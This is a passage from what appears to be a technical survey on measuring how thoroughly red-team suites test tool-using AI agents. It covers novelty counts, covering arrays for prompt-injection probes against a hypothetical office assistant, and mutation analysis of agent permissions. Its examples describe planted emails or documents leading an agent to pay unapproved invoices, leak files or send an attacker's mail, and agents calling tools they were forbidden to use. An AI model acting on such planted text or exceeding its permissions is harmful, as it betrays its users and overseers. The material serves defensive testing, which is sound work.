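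Researchers also disagree on which three things to combine. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), a system that generates test cases for agents, combines the harmful outcome, the sequence of tool calls, and the source of the risk (user or environment). Totals from different red teams are therefore comparable only if the teams used the same scheme.

### Same fix

For the people who must repair the agent, the useful number is how many repairs it needs. Chen and colleagues, whose study of March 2026 the first section introduced, build this into their definition of novelty. A new unsafe case counts as novel only if preventing it takes a safety rule that the existing benchmark doesn't already imply. Their tool, SafeAudit, applies the definition in four steps:

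1. A language model writes a rule for each benchmark case, starting with MUST or MUST NOT. The rule has to be specific, because general advice such as verifying all data did not prevent the failures.
2. A greedy search shortens the list. It picks the rule that makes the largest number of unsafe cases safe, removes those cases, and repeats with the cases that remain. A person then deletes redundant rules. The final lists had between 7 and 20 rules per environment.
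3. A generator writes new cases for the same tools, and the agent runs them as the rules are applied in sequence. A case leaves the pool the first time the agent handles it safely.
4. The uncovered rate is the share of all generated cases still in the pool after the last rule.

For the office assistant, a benchmark containing only probe A might yield a rule against paying any account that differs from the supplier's previous one. An agent that followed this rule would handle B, C and D safely, so they would not count as novel, but E would stay in the pool.

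The main experiment used 12 environments, four from each of three benchmarks, and each method generated 500 cases per environment. SafeAudit described 25 sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then wrote 20 cases for each. In one email environment with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 56.4% of SafeAudit's cases stayed unsafe, compared with 40.0% for an adapted version of SIRAJ and 31.8% for a model given only the tool descriptions and a request for failures. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of the rules, the rate varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence of a real difference.

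The uncovered rate, which Chen and colleagues present as a measure of what the benchmark misses, varies widely with the agent. In five environments from a single benchmark, it ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and from 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B, both models from 2025. Both were tested on the same benchmark, so its gaps can't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates to its stronger safety training and its ability to apply the rules to cases they don't mention.

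Part of the problem is that the uncovered rate divides by all new cases, including those the agent already handled safely without the rules. Suppose one agent handles 400 of 500 new cases unsafely before it sees any rules, and the rules fix half of them. Its uncovered rate is 200/500, or 40%. A more careful agent fails only 100 cases, and the rules again fix half, so its rate is 10%, even though the rules were equally effective for both agents. Dividing by the number of cases that were unsafe at the start would give 50% for both, which describes the benchmark better.

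A weak agent can also score well because it is unable to complete the actions an attack requires, such as making a payment. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the main experiment, had a lower uncovered rate than GPT-4o-mini in 10 of the 12 environments. It also completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks without the rules, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o-mini.

Random behaviour lowers the uncovered rate too. Since a case leaves the pool after one safe run, each rule gives the agent another chance to behave safely, even if the rule is irrelevant to the case. If the agent behaves unsafely in 90% of runs and the rules have no effect, a case has a 48% probability of staying in the pool after seven runs and a 28% probability after twelve. A benchmark with a longer list of rules would therefore seem more complete. Running each case several times per rule, and removing it only if most runs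 are safe, would reduce this effect.

Chen and colleagues' second measure gives an idea of how much the uncovered rate overstates novelty. They labelled each remaining unsafe case by how the error arose, where in the agent's work it occurred and what kind of detail separated the right action from the wrong one, then compared the labels with the benchmark's. By this count about 11% of patterns were novel, roughly half the headline figure of more than 20%. Many of the remaining cases resembled ones already in the benchmark, and the agent failed them even with the rules.

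The number of findings also depends on how broad a fix may be. A rule that nothing in an email or document can count as the user's approval would cover all five probes against the office assistant, making them one finding. A rule about accounts would make them two. The count can range from one finding, if rules are very broad, to one per probe, if they are very narrow.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, avoid part of this difficulty by recording causes instead of rules. Their unit is a "vulnerability concept", which states why an attack works, what condition makes it possible and what evidence would refute the explanation. One concept, for example, is that edits which are harmless one at a time can together remove a security check. The system has to commit to its explanation before it designs the attack, so that it can't invent one afterwards. It then accepts a concept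 only if the explanation has held in at least three tests, at least one of these confirmations did real harm, and

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations in four tests pass, at 0.67, but three in five do not, at 0.57.

Mao and colleagues found 117 concepts in tests of Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models. They then patched the enabling conditions, which reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41 points, about 14 points more than the best general defence. This is good evidence that the recorded conditions contributed to the failures. But they evaluated the patches together, so the result doesn't show that each concept needs its own repair. To show that two failures are distinct in this sense, a team would have to repair one and check that the other persists.

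### Separating attempts from successes

Most of these measures mix how much the red team tried with how much the agent resisted. A report can separate the two by giving two scores for the same list of items. Exercised coverage is the share of items for which at least one valid probe reached the agent, and successful coverage is the share for which at least one probe caused a violation. A report on the office assistant might look like this.

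| Class | Valid probes delivered | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 40 | 0 |
| Structural spoofing | 40 | 3 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 0 |
| Social engineering | 40 | 6 |
| Scenario framing | 0 | – |
| Output coercion | 12 | 0 |

Exercised coverage is five out of six, and successful coverage is two out of six. If the developers repair the assistant and the same probes then find nothing, successful coverage drops to zero, the same score as a team that ran no probes. Exercised coverage stays at five out of six, and the team can still see from the empty row what to test next. The number of probes in each row also matters, since five attempts at obfuscation are weak evidence about an agent whose behaviour varies. Estimates of unseen failures address the separate question of whether more attempts would be likely to find something new.

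Exercised coverage needs the same care as a forbidden edge in the previous section, and shouldn't include attacks that exist only in the plan. In a second benchmark that Damianakis and Psounis used, the model writing AutoPI's attacks declined some of the goals, so 24% of the attempts in AutoPI's full search produced no usable text. Scenarios that AutoPI failed to break averaged 378 runs instead of the planned 529.

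The label should also come from the finished text, not from the instruction to the model that wrote it. In just over a quarter of the scenarios that AutoPI's sweep broke, the text showed no sign of the sub-technique the writing model had been asked to use. AutoPI labels only the successes, which reduces the labelling work but makes exercised coverage impossible to calculate. Labelling a random sample of the failed probes would be enough for a rough estimate.

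The same separation works for triples. He and colleagues keep a map of confirmed vulnerabilities, partial successes, failed attempts and untested combinations, and they don't treat a failed attempt as proof of security. In one of their illustrations, the agent read a planted calendar entry in all four tests and sent the attacker's email in two of them. A route that required confirmation was blocked, and a route into the agent's long-term memory was still untested. Reporting only the 50% success rate would have left out the memory route.

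## Coverage of combinations and orderings

A suite can exercise every technique class and every place where an attacker might plant text, yet never try a particular technique in a particular place. This matters for what testers call interaction faults, which cause a failure only when several conditions hold at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a program that runs its faulty code only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Two tests that each meet only one of these conditions will both pass.

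An office assistant could have a fault that appears only when two conditions occur together. For example, it might normally ask before paying, but skip the question when the user has told it to handle everything and an uploaded document falsely claims that the payment was approved. A suite that tests each condition separately will never trigger the unapproved payment.

### Covering arrays

A factor is anything the testers vary, such as where the hostile text sits, and each factor has a list of values. The t-way coverage of a suite is the share of all combinations of values of any t factors that appear in at least one test. A covering array is a set of tests whose t-way coverage is 100%.

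Covering arrays can be small because each test covers many combinations. A test that sets five factors, for example, covers ten pairs. The 2010 guide by Kuhn and co-authors for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an application that must run on 72 platforms, where ten tests cover every pair of components. A panel with 34 on–off switches has 17 billion settings, but 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches. For n factors with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of t factors grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests, while adding values or raising t requires many.

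A low t can leave an obvious gap. The guide covers every pair of settings of three switches with four tests:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

No test has all three switches on, so a fault that needs all three will escape.

### How many factors a failure takes

The right value of t depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger real failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted these conditions in 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical-device recalls, the Mozilla browser and the Apache server. The 2010 guide adds two more systems. The table gives the percentage of failures that testers could trigger with at most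 the stated number of factors.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | – | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, and the others arose naturally. No failure needed more than six factors, but testing only pairs would have missed between 3% and 47% of them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though such testing is not guaranteed to find every defect.

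Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough information to count the conditions. Failures with many conditions are harder to reproduce and explain, so the other 233 recalls may include a larger share of them. Some browser and server reports didn't make clear which conditions were necessary, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, which biases those counts upward. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

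The 2004 paper includes a result from software a little closer to an agent, the planning program that operated NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of the bugs that stopped the planner from finding a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

### Measuring a suite that already exists

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, shows how to measure the coverage of any list of tests, even one that wasn't built as a covering array. Its example has four tests of four yes/no variables. These variables allow 24 pairs of values, and the tests include 19 of them, so total coverage is 79%. Simple coverage, a stricter score, counts only the pairs of variables whose four combinations of values all appear. Two of the six pairs qualify,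 for a score of 33%. Because the two scores can differ this much for the same suite, a report should state which one it uses.

NIST developed the method for a spacecraft whose engineers had written 7,489 tests. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei explain in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* that the engineers chose the tests by careful judgment and did not aim for combination coverage. The software had 82 variables, most of them with two values. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gives the suite's coverage as 0.940 for pairs, 0.831 for triples, 0.668 for sets of four and 0.536 for sets of five. The variables allow 14,761 pairs of values, so the tests missed nearly 900 of them.

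Other suites on the same list have lower coverage. Tests of a train-control system cover 83% of pairs but only 10% of sets of six, and two data-analytics suites at Adobe cover 12% of pairs and 1% of triples.

### Scoring probes for the office assistant

To apply the measure to the office assistant, a red team might choose these factors:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Where the hostile text enters | Email body, email attachment, uploaded document, name of an uploaded file | 4 |
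| Main technique | The six PIAtlas classes | 6 |
| Tool the text is aimed at | `read_mail`, `search_files`, `send_mail`, `pay_invoice` | 4 |
| What the user delegates | A summary, one named task, everything in the inbox | 3 |
| Confirmation button | Required, not required | 2 |

There are 4 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 576 full combinations, which contain 140 different pairs and 500 different triples. Covering the pairs takes at least 24 probes, because the four entry points and six techniques form 24 pairs and each probe can cover only one of them. With a careful arrangement of the other values, 24 probes are enough. Covering the triples takes at least 96 probes, because the entry points, techniques and tools form 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 triples.

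Some of these combinations may be impossible. If only `send_mail` and `pay_invoice` can have a confirmation button, no probe can target `read_mail` or `search_files` with the button required. That removes two pairs, leaving 138; 26 triples, leaving 474; and 144 full combinations, leaving 432. Kuhn and colleagues count only valid combinations, because otherwise even a suite that covered every valid combination would score below 100%. In a smaller example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), constraints reduce 36 possible tests to 34.

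A red team should exclude only combinations that cannot occur, and keep those that the rules forbid. For example, the owner's rules may forbid a payment without the user's confirmation, but a team that excluded this combination would omit the attack it most needs to try.

Now take a suite of six probes. The Norvik Print probe comes first.

| Probe | Entry | Technique | Tool | Delegated | Button |
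|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email body | Social engineering | `pay_invoice` | One task | No |
| 2 | Email body | Structural spoofing | `pay_invoice` | One task | Yes |
| 3 | Uploaded document | Social engineering | `pay_invoice` | One task | No |
| 4 | Email body | Social engineering | `send_mail` | Everything | No |
| 5 | Attachment | Instruction manipulation | `send_mail` | Everything | No |
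| 6 | Uploaded document | Structural spoofing | `search_files` | Everything | No |

The six probes contain 60 pairs, but many are repeats, so the suite covers only 43 of the 138 valid pairs (31%). Half of the probes target payments, but none of those runs with everything delegated, when the assistant has the most freedom. A reworded copy of probe 1 would cover no new pairs, while a probe that uses scenario framing in a file name, targets `pay_invoice`, and runs with everything delegated and the button required would cover nine, raising coverage to 38%.

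The score also depends on how the testers divide up the factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for systems that answer questions about images. If the altered image is one factor and the altered question is another, covering all pairs means testing every image with every question. If the type and severity of each alteration are separate factors, a much smaller set of tests covers all pairs, but it guarantees less.

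The office assistant's techniques raise the same problem because one injection can use several classes, while the table allows only one. Replacing that row with six yes/no factors, one for each class, gives 278 pairs before exclusions, but the minimum number of probes falls from 24 to 16. The new model includes pairs of techniques used together, which the old one couldn't represent. But its probes would often combine several techniques, so the team would struggle to tell which one worked. Damianakis and Psounis suggest testing the classes one at a time and then combining those that tend to occur together. They present this as a design idea and haven't shown that it finds attacks faster.

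### Combinations in published agent tests

Researchers have begun to apply pairwise coverage to prompt injection. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes attacks with nine two-valued properties, such as whether the injected text is visible and whether it acts unconditionally. The nine properties form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, for 144 combinations in all. Most benchmarks use attacks that are visible, unconditional, written in plain form and delivered in one piece, and that leave the agent unmodified. Of the 36 combinations of two less common values, 15 (42%) appear in none of the benchmarks examined.

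The number of attacks can't explain this gap. If all combinations were possible, six well-chosen attacks could cover all 144 pairs of values for the nine yes/no factors. *The Devil is in the Context* notes that encoding or obfuscating existing attacks would often fill gaps without changing the task or the attacker's goal. Other gaps require new attacks or agents with more capabilities.

A probe suite can include every value of two factors and still miss a flaw in an agent if it omits some combinations of those values. *AgentBoundary* (2026) makes four versions of one agent task by separately varying whether an action looks risky and whether it is permitted. An agent that judged actions by appearance would pass a suite containing only risky-looking forbidden actions and harmless-looking permitted ones, which covers both values of each factor but only half of the pairs. The agent would fail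 the other two versions, by refusing a permitted action that looks risky or taking a forbidden action that looks harmless.

### Harms that need three conditions

Data theft through an agent usually requires at least three conditions: the agent reads text that an attacker wrote, has access to private data, and can send that data out. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces CCL-Bench, which turns cases from existing agent-security benchmarks into matched variants that differ in their capabilities. The paper uses these variants to estimate higher-order interactions, such as the "superadditive risk" of untrusted text, private data and an outbound channel, where the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks.

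Statisticians commonly calculate a three-way interaction as

I = R(UPO) − R(UP) − R(UO) − R(PO) + R(U) + R(P) + R(O) − R(∅),

where R is the attack success rate with the listed conditions present: untrusted text (U), private data (P) and an outbound channel (O). Suppose the rate is zero with no condition or only one, 2% with any two, and 30% with all three. The interaction is then 30 − 6 = 24 percentage points. A suite that tested only two conditions at a time would give little warning of it.

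Across tasks from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 27.03% of the time. The paper's defence, which represents dangerous sets of capabilities as groups and makes the least disruptive change it can find to an unsafe tool call, reduced the rate to 1.18%. The drop is good evidence for treating capabilities as groups in a defence, but it doesn't show how much of the 27.03% came from the three-way interaction, because that depends on the rates for the separate variants.

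Lin and colleagues counted leaks between two allowed tools, a related problem that Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call permission laundering in *ChainCaps*. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) compares such failures with feature interactions, a long-standing problem in which software features that work separately cause trouble when combined.

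If a team switched these three conditions on and off, the four tests in the switch table would cover every pair of settings but still miss the theft. But the office assistant always has private files and can always send mail, so any probe with planted text meets all three conditions. The number of factors behind a failure therefore depends partly on what the testers choose to vary.

### Orderings

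A covering array does not account for the order of actions, although order can determine whether an agent does harm. An assistant that searches for a price list and then sends an email may leak the list, but an email sent before the search can't contain its results.

In their 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues deal with this through sequence covering arrays. Such an array is a set of runs in which any t events occur in every possible order at least once, with other events allowed in between. The office assistant's four tools have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ordered triples. A run that uses each tool once contains four of them, so the team needs at least six runs. The guide's example for four events achieves exactly that, and applied to the assistant it gives these runs:

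| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_mail` | `pay_invoice` | `search_files` | `send_mail` |
| 2 | `search_files` | `read_mail` | `send_mail` | `pay_invoice` |
| 3 | `search_files` | `pay_invoice` | `send_mail` | `read_mail` |
| 4 | `send_mail` | `read_mail` | `search_files` | `pay_invoice` |
| 5 | `send_mail` | `pay_invoice` | `search_files` | `read_mail` |
| 6 | `pay_invoice` | `read_mail` | `send_mail` | `search_files` |

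Run 1 is the only run in which the assistant reads a planted email, then searches the files, then sends a message. Two runs cover every ordered pair of events, one in any order and the other in reverse. With ten events, 14 runs cover all 720 ordered triples, while testing every possible order would take 3,628,800.

NIST developed these arrays for a system in which technicians connected devices to a laptop by hand, so the testers could dictate the order. An agent chooses its own order and may not follow the sequence a task encourages, so ordering coverage should be measured from the recorded trajectories. Prepared replies like those of Kohl and colleagues can force a sequence, but they test only the software around the model.

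Agents also repeat calls, but each run in the array uses every event once. To include the double payment after a timeout, the team would have to list the timeout and the second payment request as separate events. Kuhn (2023) extends the approach from the order of single events to the order of combinations of inputs. This extension would suit attacks in which one message prepares the agent for a later one.

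Testers should take as much care when ruling out impossible orders as when ruling out impossible combinations. In the laptop test, NIST's team ruled out running a scan before opening the application. But it kept one run in which all the devices were connected before the computer started, because a user could do this by mistake. A red team should likewise keep runs in which the assistant pays before receiving confirmation.

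Some researchers already generate agent tasks to cover more sequences. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) does this for conversational agents, and models that had scored near the maximum on an existing benchmark did worse on the new tasks. These tasks, which measure competence, are also deliberately difficult, so we can't attribute the drop to wider coverage alone.

### Repeated runs

The arithmetic so far assumes that one run is enough to test a combination. If a combination causes a failure in a share f of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 10%, it takes 29 runs to reach 95%. The 24 probes that cover every pair then need 696 runs, and the minimum of 96 probes for triples needs 2,784. If the failure occurs in 1% of runs, the 24 probes need 7,176 runs.

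For the office assistant, this removes most of the saving. There are only 432 full combinations, so 696 runs would be enough to test each one at least once. Building 29 different covering arrays is better than repeating the same 24 probes 29 times. Each pair still gets at least 29 runs, but with different values of the other factors, and the suite covers many more triples. Repeating a probe exactly is still useful when the team wants to know how often that particular attack works.

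Published tests often use far fewer repeats. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) tests CapScope, a system that limits what coding agents may do, on five tasks with hostile text in one of five places, and runs each combination of task and place three times. CapScope let the injected action through in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 for three simpler policies, a difference too large to be due to chance. But if a failure occurs 10% of the time in only one combination, three runs have only a 27% chance of revealing it. If the failure depends only on the place, the 15 runs for that place raise the chance to 79%.

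Random variation can also make an interaction seem stronger than it is. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 on–off combinations of five agent components, using a small language model to answer questions. In a single sweep, the agent with only tool use scored 0.284, and adding any other components lowered the score. Over ten repetitions with different random seeds, tool use alone averaged 0.233 and one two-component version averaged 0.227, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some larger combinations still did clearly worse. A red team that finds a dangerous pair in one sweep should repeat the sweep before redesigning the agent.

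### Whether the premises hold for agents

The case for a low t is based on conventional software. In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues argued that testing all combinations of n factors is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if no failure involves more than n factors, behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, and the variables have few distinct values. Tool-using agents don't meet the last two conditions, and nobody knows whether they meet the first.

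One possible explanation for the old finding also doesn't apply to language models. The 2010 guide reports that of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 94% involved at most two. If few branches depend on many variables, few failures should too. A language model has no such list of branches, and its response can depend on everything in its context at once.

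Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, leaves open whether the few-factor pattern holds for autonomous systems. The driving accidents he cites involved two or three conditions, such as a white truck against a bright sky, but they are too few to establish a rule. *TestifAI* (2026) likewise describes the pattern as an assumption when testers apply combinatorial methods to deep learning. Kuhn also observes that as software is tested and used more, fewer of the remaining failures have a single cause. A heavily tested agent may therefore need a higher t than a new one.

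Red teams could collect the missing evidence from attacks that already work, using a method called base choice, which starts with one test and changes one factor at a time. For the office assistant, this takes 15 probes, which cover 66 of the 138 valid pairs (48%). Suppose the original attack makes an unconfirmed payment. If, over repeated runs, it still works from every entry point and with every technique, but stops working when the team adds the confirmation button, then the button matters and the entry point and technique probably don't. Counting the factors that matter in each of many failures would produce a table for agents like the one for software failures.

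The values are harder to justify than the number of factors. Testers of ordinary software divide a range into groups that the program should treat alike, then test the edges of each group. If a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300 but its code accepts only amounts below $300, a test withdrawal of exactly $300 reveals the mistake. A team can test an agent's payment limits in the same way. But persuasive emails have no such edges between them, and an agent may not treat two examples of social engineering alike.

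*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) uses PAIR, an automated attack on language models, to illustrate the problem with testing only one variant of an attack. PAIR comes with three templates: role play, logical appeal and an appeal to authority. The paper found that testing only one template would miss prompts on which another succeeds. It recommends reporting the success rate for each variant and the share of cases in which at least one variant succeeds.

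Finer categories help, but they quickly increase the number of probes needed. If the office assistant's team replaced the six technique classes with PIAtlas's 131 published sub-techniques, covering every pair would take at least 524 probes instead of 24, and each sub-technique could still be worded in countless ways.

Adding a forgotten factor requires far fewer extra probes. The office assistant's double payment, for example, depends on a timeout. A yes/no factor for timeouts would add 38 pairs, but the lower limit for covering every pair would stay at 24 probes.

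## Mutation analysis of an agent's rules and permissions

A suite can exercise every permission and every pair of conditions without revealing that one of the permissions is wrong. Mutation analysis checks for this by planting known faults. Testers copy the agent system, change one thing in each copy, and run the suite on the original and every copy. Suppose one copy of the office assistant pays invoices without waiting for the user to confirm. If the suite's results are the same for that copy and the original, a clean result on the original is no evidence that the confirmation step works.

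### Mutants, kills and survivors

The idea goes back to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, presented it to working programmers. Each altered copy is a mutant. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

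An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, a 2026 article by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of changing the condition x > 0 to x ≠ 0 where x can never be negative. The mutation score excludes equivalent mutants, so if a team makes 40 mutants, four of them equivalent, and the suite kills 27, the score is 27/36, or 75%.

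The hard part is telling which surviving mutants are equivalent to the original. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) prove in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that an automatic method for producing a fully adequate test set would also decide whether two programs are equivalent, which is impossible for most useful programming languages. In practice, somebody has to check whether each survivor is equivalent or is a sign of something the suite doesn't test.

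Mutation analysis can find gaps in testing that coverage metrics miss, because those metrics record whether code ran, not whether any test checked the result. Trail of Bits used it to find a serious vulnerability that coverage metrics had missed in Arkis, a blockchain protocol. The vulnerability would have let attackers drain funds.

### Whether the assumptions hold for agents

Nobody can plant every possible fault, so mutation analysis plants one small fault at a time. Two assumptions justify this. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers mostly make small mistakes, so a program is either correct or close to a correct one. The coupling effect is that tests that catch simple faults usually catch complex ones too.

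Budd and colleagues prove a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, which an agent's permissions often resemble. Each rule in such a table gives a yes, a no or a "don't care" for every condition, followed by the actions to take. Each mutant changes one "don't care" to yes or no. Under certain assumptions, a test set that exercises every rule and kills all these mutants also distinguishes the table from every other consistent table with the same conditions and actions. A table with n conditions has 2ⁿ possible inputs, but it needs at most twice as many tests as it has entries.

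One assumption is that no two rules lead to the same actions, and the result can fail without it. Budd and colleagues give an example of two tables with four conditions each. Eight tests kill every mutant of the first table but don't distinguish it from the second, which treats a ninth input differently. Most rules in a permission table end in "allow" or "deny", so rules share actions and the proof doesn't cover such tables.

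The competent programmer hypothesis is plausible for the parts of an agent that people configure. Someone may forget a handoff, grant the wrong tool or lift a restriction during an update. The hypothesis makes little sense for the model's own behaviour, which comes from training. Nobody wrote that behaviour, so there is no small mistake to undo and no known correct version close to it. Instructions to the model fall in between, because people write them but a small change in wording can have a large effect on behaviour or none.

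The coupling effect may also fail for agents because they often have layered defences. Suppose an input filter and a check on recipients can each stop the same leak. Removing either one alone causes no leak, so if only leaks count as kills, both mutants look equivalent and are excluded from the score. The suite could then score 100% without testing what happens when both defences fail.

In the AgentAssay paper, Bhardwaj gives a formula for what a mutation score would be worth if coupling held. A suite with score τ would detect a real change of size δ with a probability of at least

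τ(1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)),

where δ₀ depends on the average effect of one planted fault. For a score of 80% and a change as large as δ₀, the bound is 51%. But Bhardwaj concedes that nobody has validated the coupling assumption for agents at scale.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) gives some indirect evidence from neural networks. The study used 86 real bugs to check whether inputs that kill mutants also expose real faults. The link was stronger for mutants made before training than for those made by altering a trained network, which suggests that coupling depends on how testers plant the fault.

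### Fourteen ways to break a workflow

Kahani and Bagherzadeh planted faults in the ten workflows from their coverage study, including the airline program. They defined fourteen mutation operators (recipes for making mutants) in four families. The table also gives the number of mutants they ran, how many of those could lead to a forbidden call, and the score of the best ordinary suite when a change of outcome counts as a kill.

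| Family | Planted fault | Mutants | Could lead to a forbidden call | Best ordinary suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Remove a handoff | 40 | 0 | 0.769 |
| | Send a handoff to the wrong agent | 96 | 0 | 0.684 |
| | Reverse a handoff | 36 | 0 | 0.857 |
| | Add a handoff | 120 | 0 | 0.554 |
| Tools | Remove an allowed tool | 63 | 0 | 1.000 |
| | Replace an allowed tool with another | 157 | 61 | 0.961 |
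| | Make a tool return an error or malformed data | 80 | 0 | 0.726 |
| | Rename a tool | 45 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Restrictions | Turn a forbidden tool into an allowed one | 126 | 116 | 0.616 |
| | Turn an allowed tool into a forbidden one | 63 | 0 | 0.968 |
| | Delete a restriction without granting permission | 126 | 0 | 0.280 |
| Agents and instructions | Remove an agent | 38 | 0 | 1.000 |
| | Swap two agents' instructions | 47 | 0 | 0.628 |
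| | Clear an agent's instructions | 47 | 0 | 0.378 |

The operators produced 1,873 mutants. To limit the cost, Kahani and Bagherzadeh kept at most 50 per operator for each workflow, or ten for the largest, which left 1,084. As in the coverage study, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a request for each obligation and ran the agents. They ran each mutant only on requests connected to the part that had changed. They ran every test three times and counted a mutant as killed if at least two of the three runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs.

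There were three kill criteria:

- **Observed coordination.** The set of tools called, handoffs made or forbidden calls recorded is different. Removing the handoff from `triage_agent` to `faq_agent` has this effect, since a question about baggage no longer reaches the specialist.
- **Outcome.** The agent completes a task it used to refuse, refuses one it used to complete, or takes its steps in a different order. If a lookup tool starts returning errors, the agent may call the same tools as before but be unable to answer.
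- **Forbidden call.** The mutant succeeds in calling a tool that the original forbids.

The analysis compared four suites. The first covered agents within two handoffs of the entry agent, along with their allowed tools, to imitate a developer's quick checks. An end-to-end suite had one request per agent, plus one tool request for each agent with an allowed tool. A random suite sampled 10% of the obligations, and the reference suite included all 403.

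| Suite | Coordination (983 killable) | Outcome (1,010 killable) | Forbidden call (177 killable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| End-to-end | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Reference | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The developer suite was the best of the ordinary suites, but it missed 78 of the 177 mutants that could make a forbidden call. An agent with too many permissions can still do its normal work, so tests of that work are unlikely to reveal the extra permissions.

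### Reading the 1,084-mutant study

The reference suite's score is perfect by construction, because the suite contains every request and a mutant counted as killable only if at least one request killed it. On coordination, 101 mutants survived every request, so the score excludes them. Some may be equivalent to the original, and others may be real faults that the requests failed to expose. If all 101 were real faults, the reference suite would score 0.907.

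The suites also differ in size. The random suite had about 40 requests, the end-to-end suite at most 98 and the reference suite 403. The random suite achieved almost half the reference suite's score with a tenth of the requests, so part of the gap comes from running more tests. A fair test of the selection method would compare suites of equal size.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute the gap on restriction faults to probes of forbidden edges, which they say only the reference suite contains. But 248 of the 403 obligations are forbidden edges, so a uniform 10% sample should include about 25 of them. The random suite therefore probably probed some forbidden edges, though too few to do well.

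Some kills may be due to chance. If an unmodified agent shows its usual behaviour on a certain request in 70% of runs, an identical copy has a 22% probability of departing from that behaviour in at least two of three runs, which would count as a kill. Over five such requests, the probability of at least one false kill rises to 70%, and larger suites have more opportunities for them. The paper states that it will report how often false kills occurred but gives no figure. Running some unmodified copies through the same procedure would have measured the rate. However, a smaller pilot produced the same overall pattern, with the reference suite first and the random suite last, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking.

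Deleting a restriction was the hardest fault to detect, with scores of 0.19 to 0.28 for the ordinary suites, but these scores are the most misleading because the deletion doesn't give the agent more capability. The operator deletes the restriction without granting permission, so the agent still can't call the tool, and none of the 126 mutants could produce a forbidden call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute the low scores to added capability, which contradicts their own definition of the operator. The kills must come from other differences, such as a log that no longer records a blocked attempt. The operator that turns a forbidden tool into an allowed one matters more to a red team, and the developer suite scored 0.616 on it.

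Agents made the newly allowed call in 116 of the 126 mutants that lifted a restriction. In the earlier coverage study, requests led agents to attempt only 23 of 248 forbidden calls. Different requests may explain part of this gap, but agents may also be less likely to try tools they identify as forbidden. In the airline program, for example, the original `faq_agent` tells the user that it may not use `update_seat`. Lifting a restriction may therefore remove both the block and the agent's tendency to avoid the call.

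All the results come from one small model and one toolkit, and a stronger model might be more or less likely to use a permission it shouldn't have. The coordination and outcome criteria compare each trajectory with the original agent's, but a red team usually looks only for violations. A suite could therefore score well on coordination even if its own oracles detect no violations. The forbidden-call score is closest to what a red team needs, although it also counts calls that may be harmless.

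### Deciding a kill when behaviour varies

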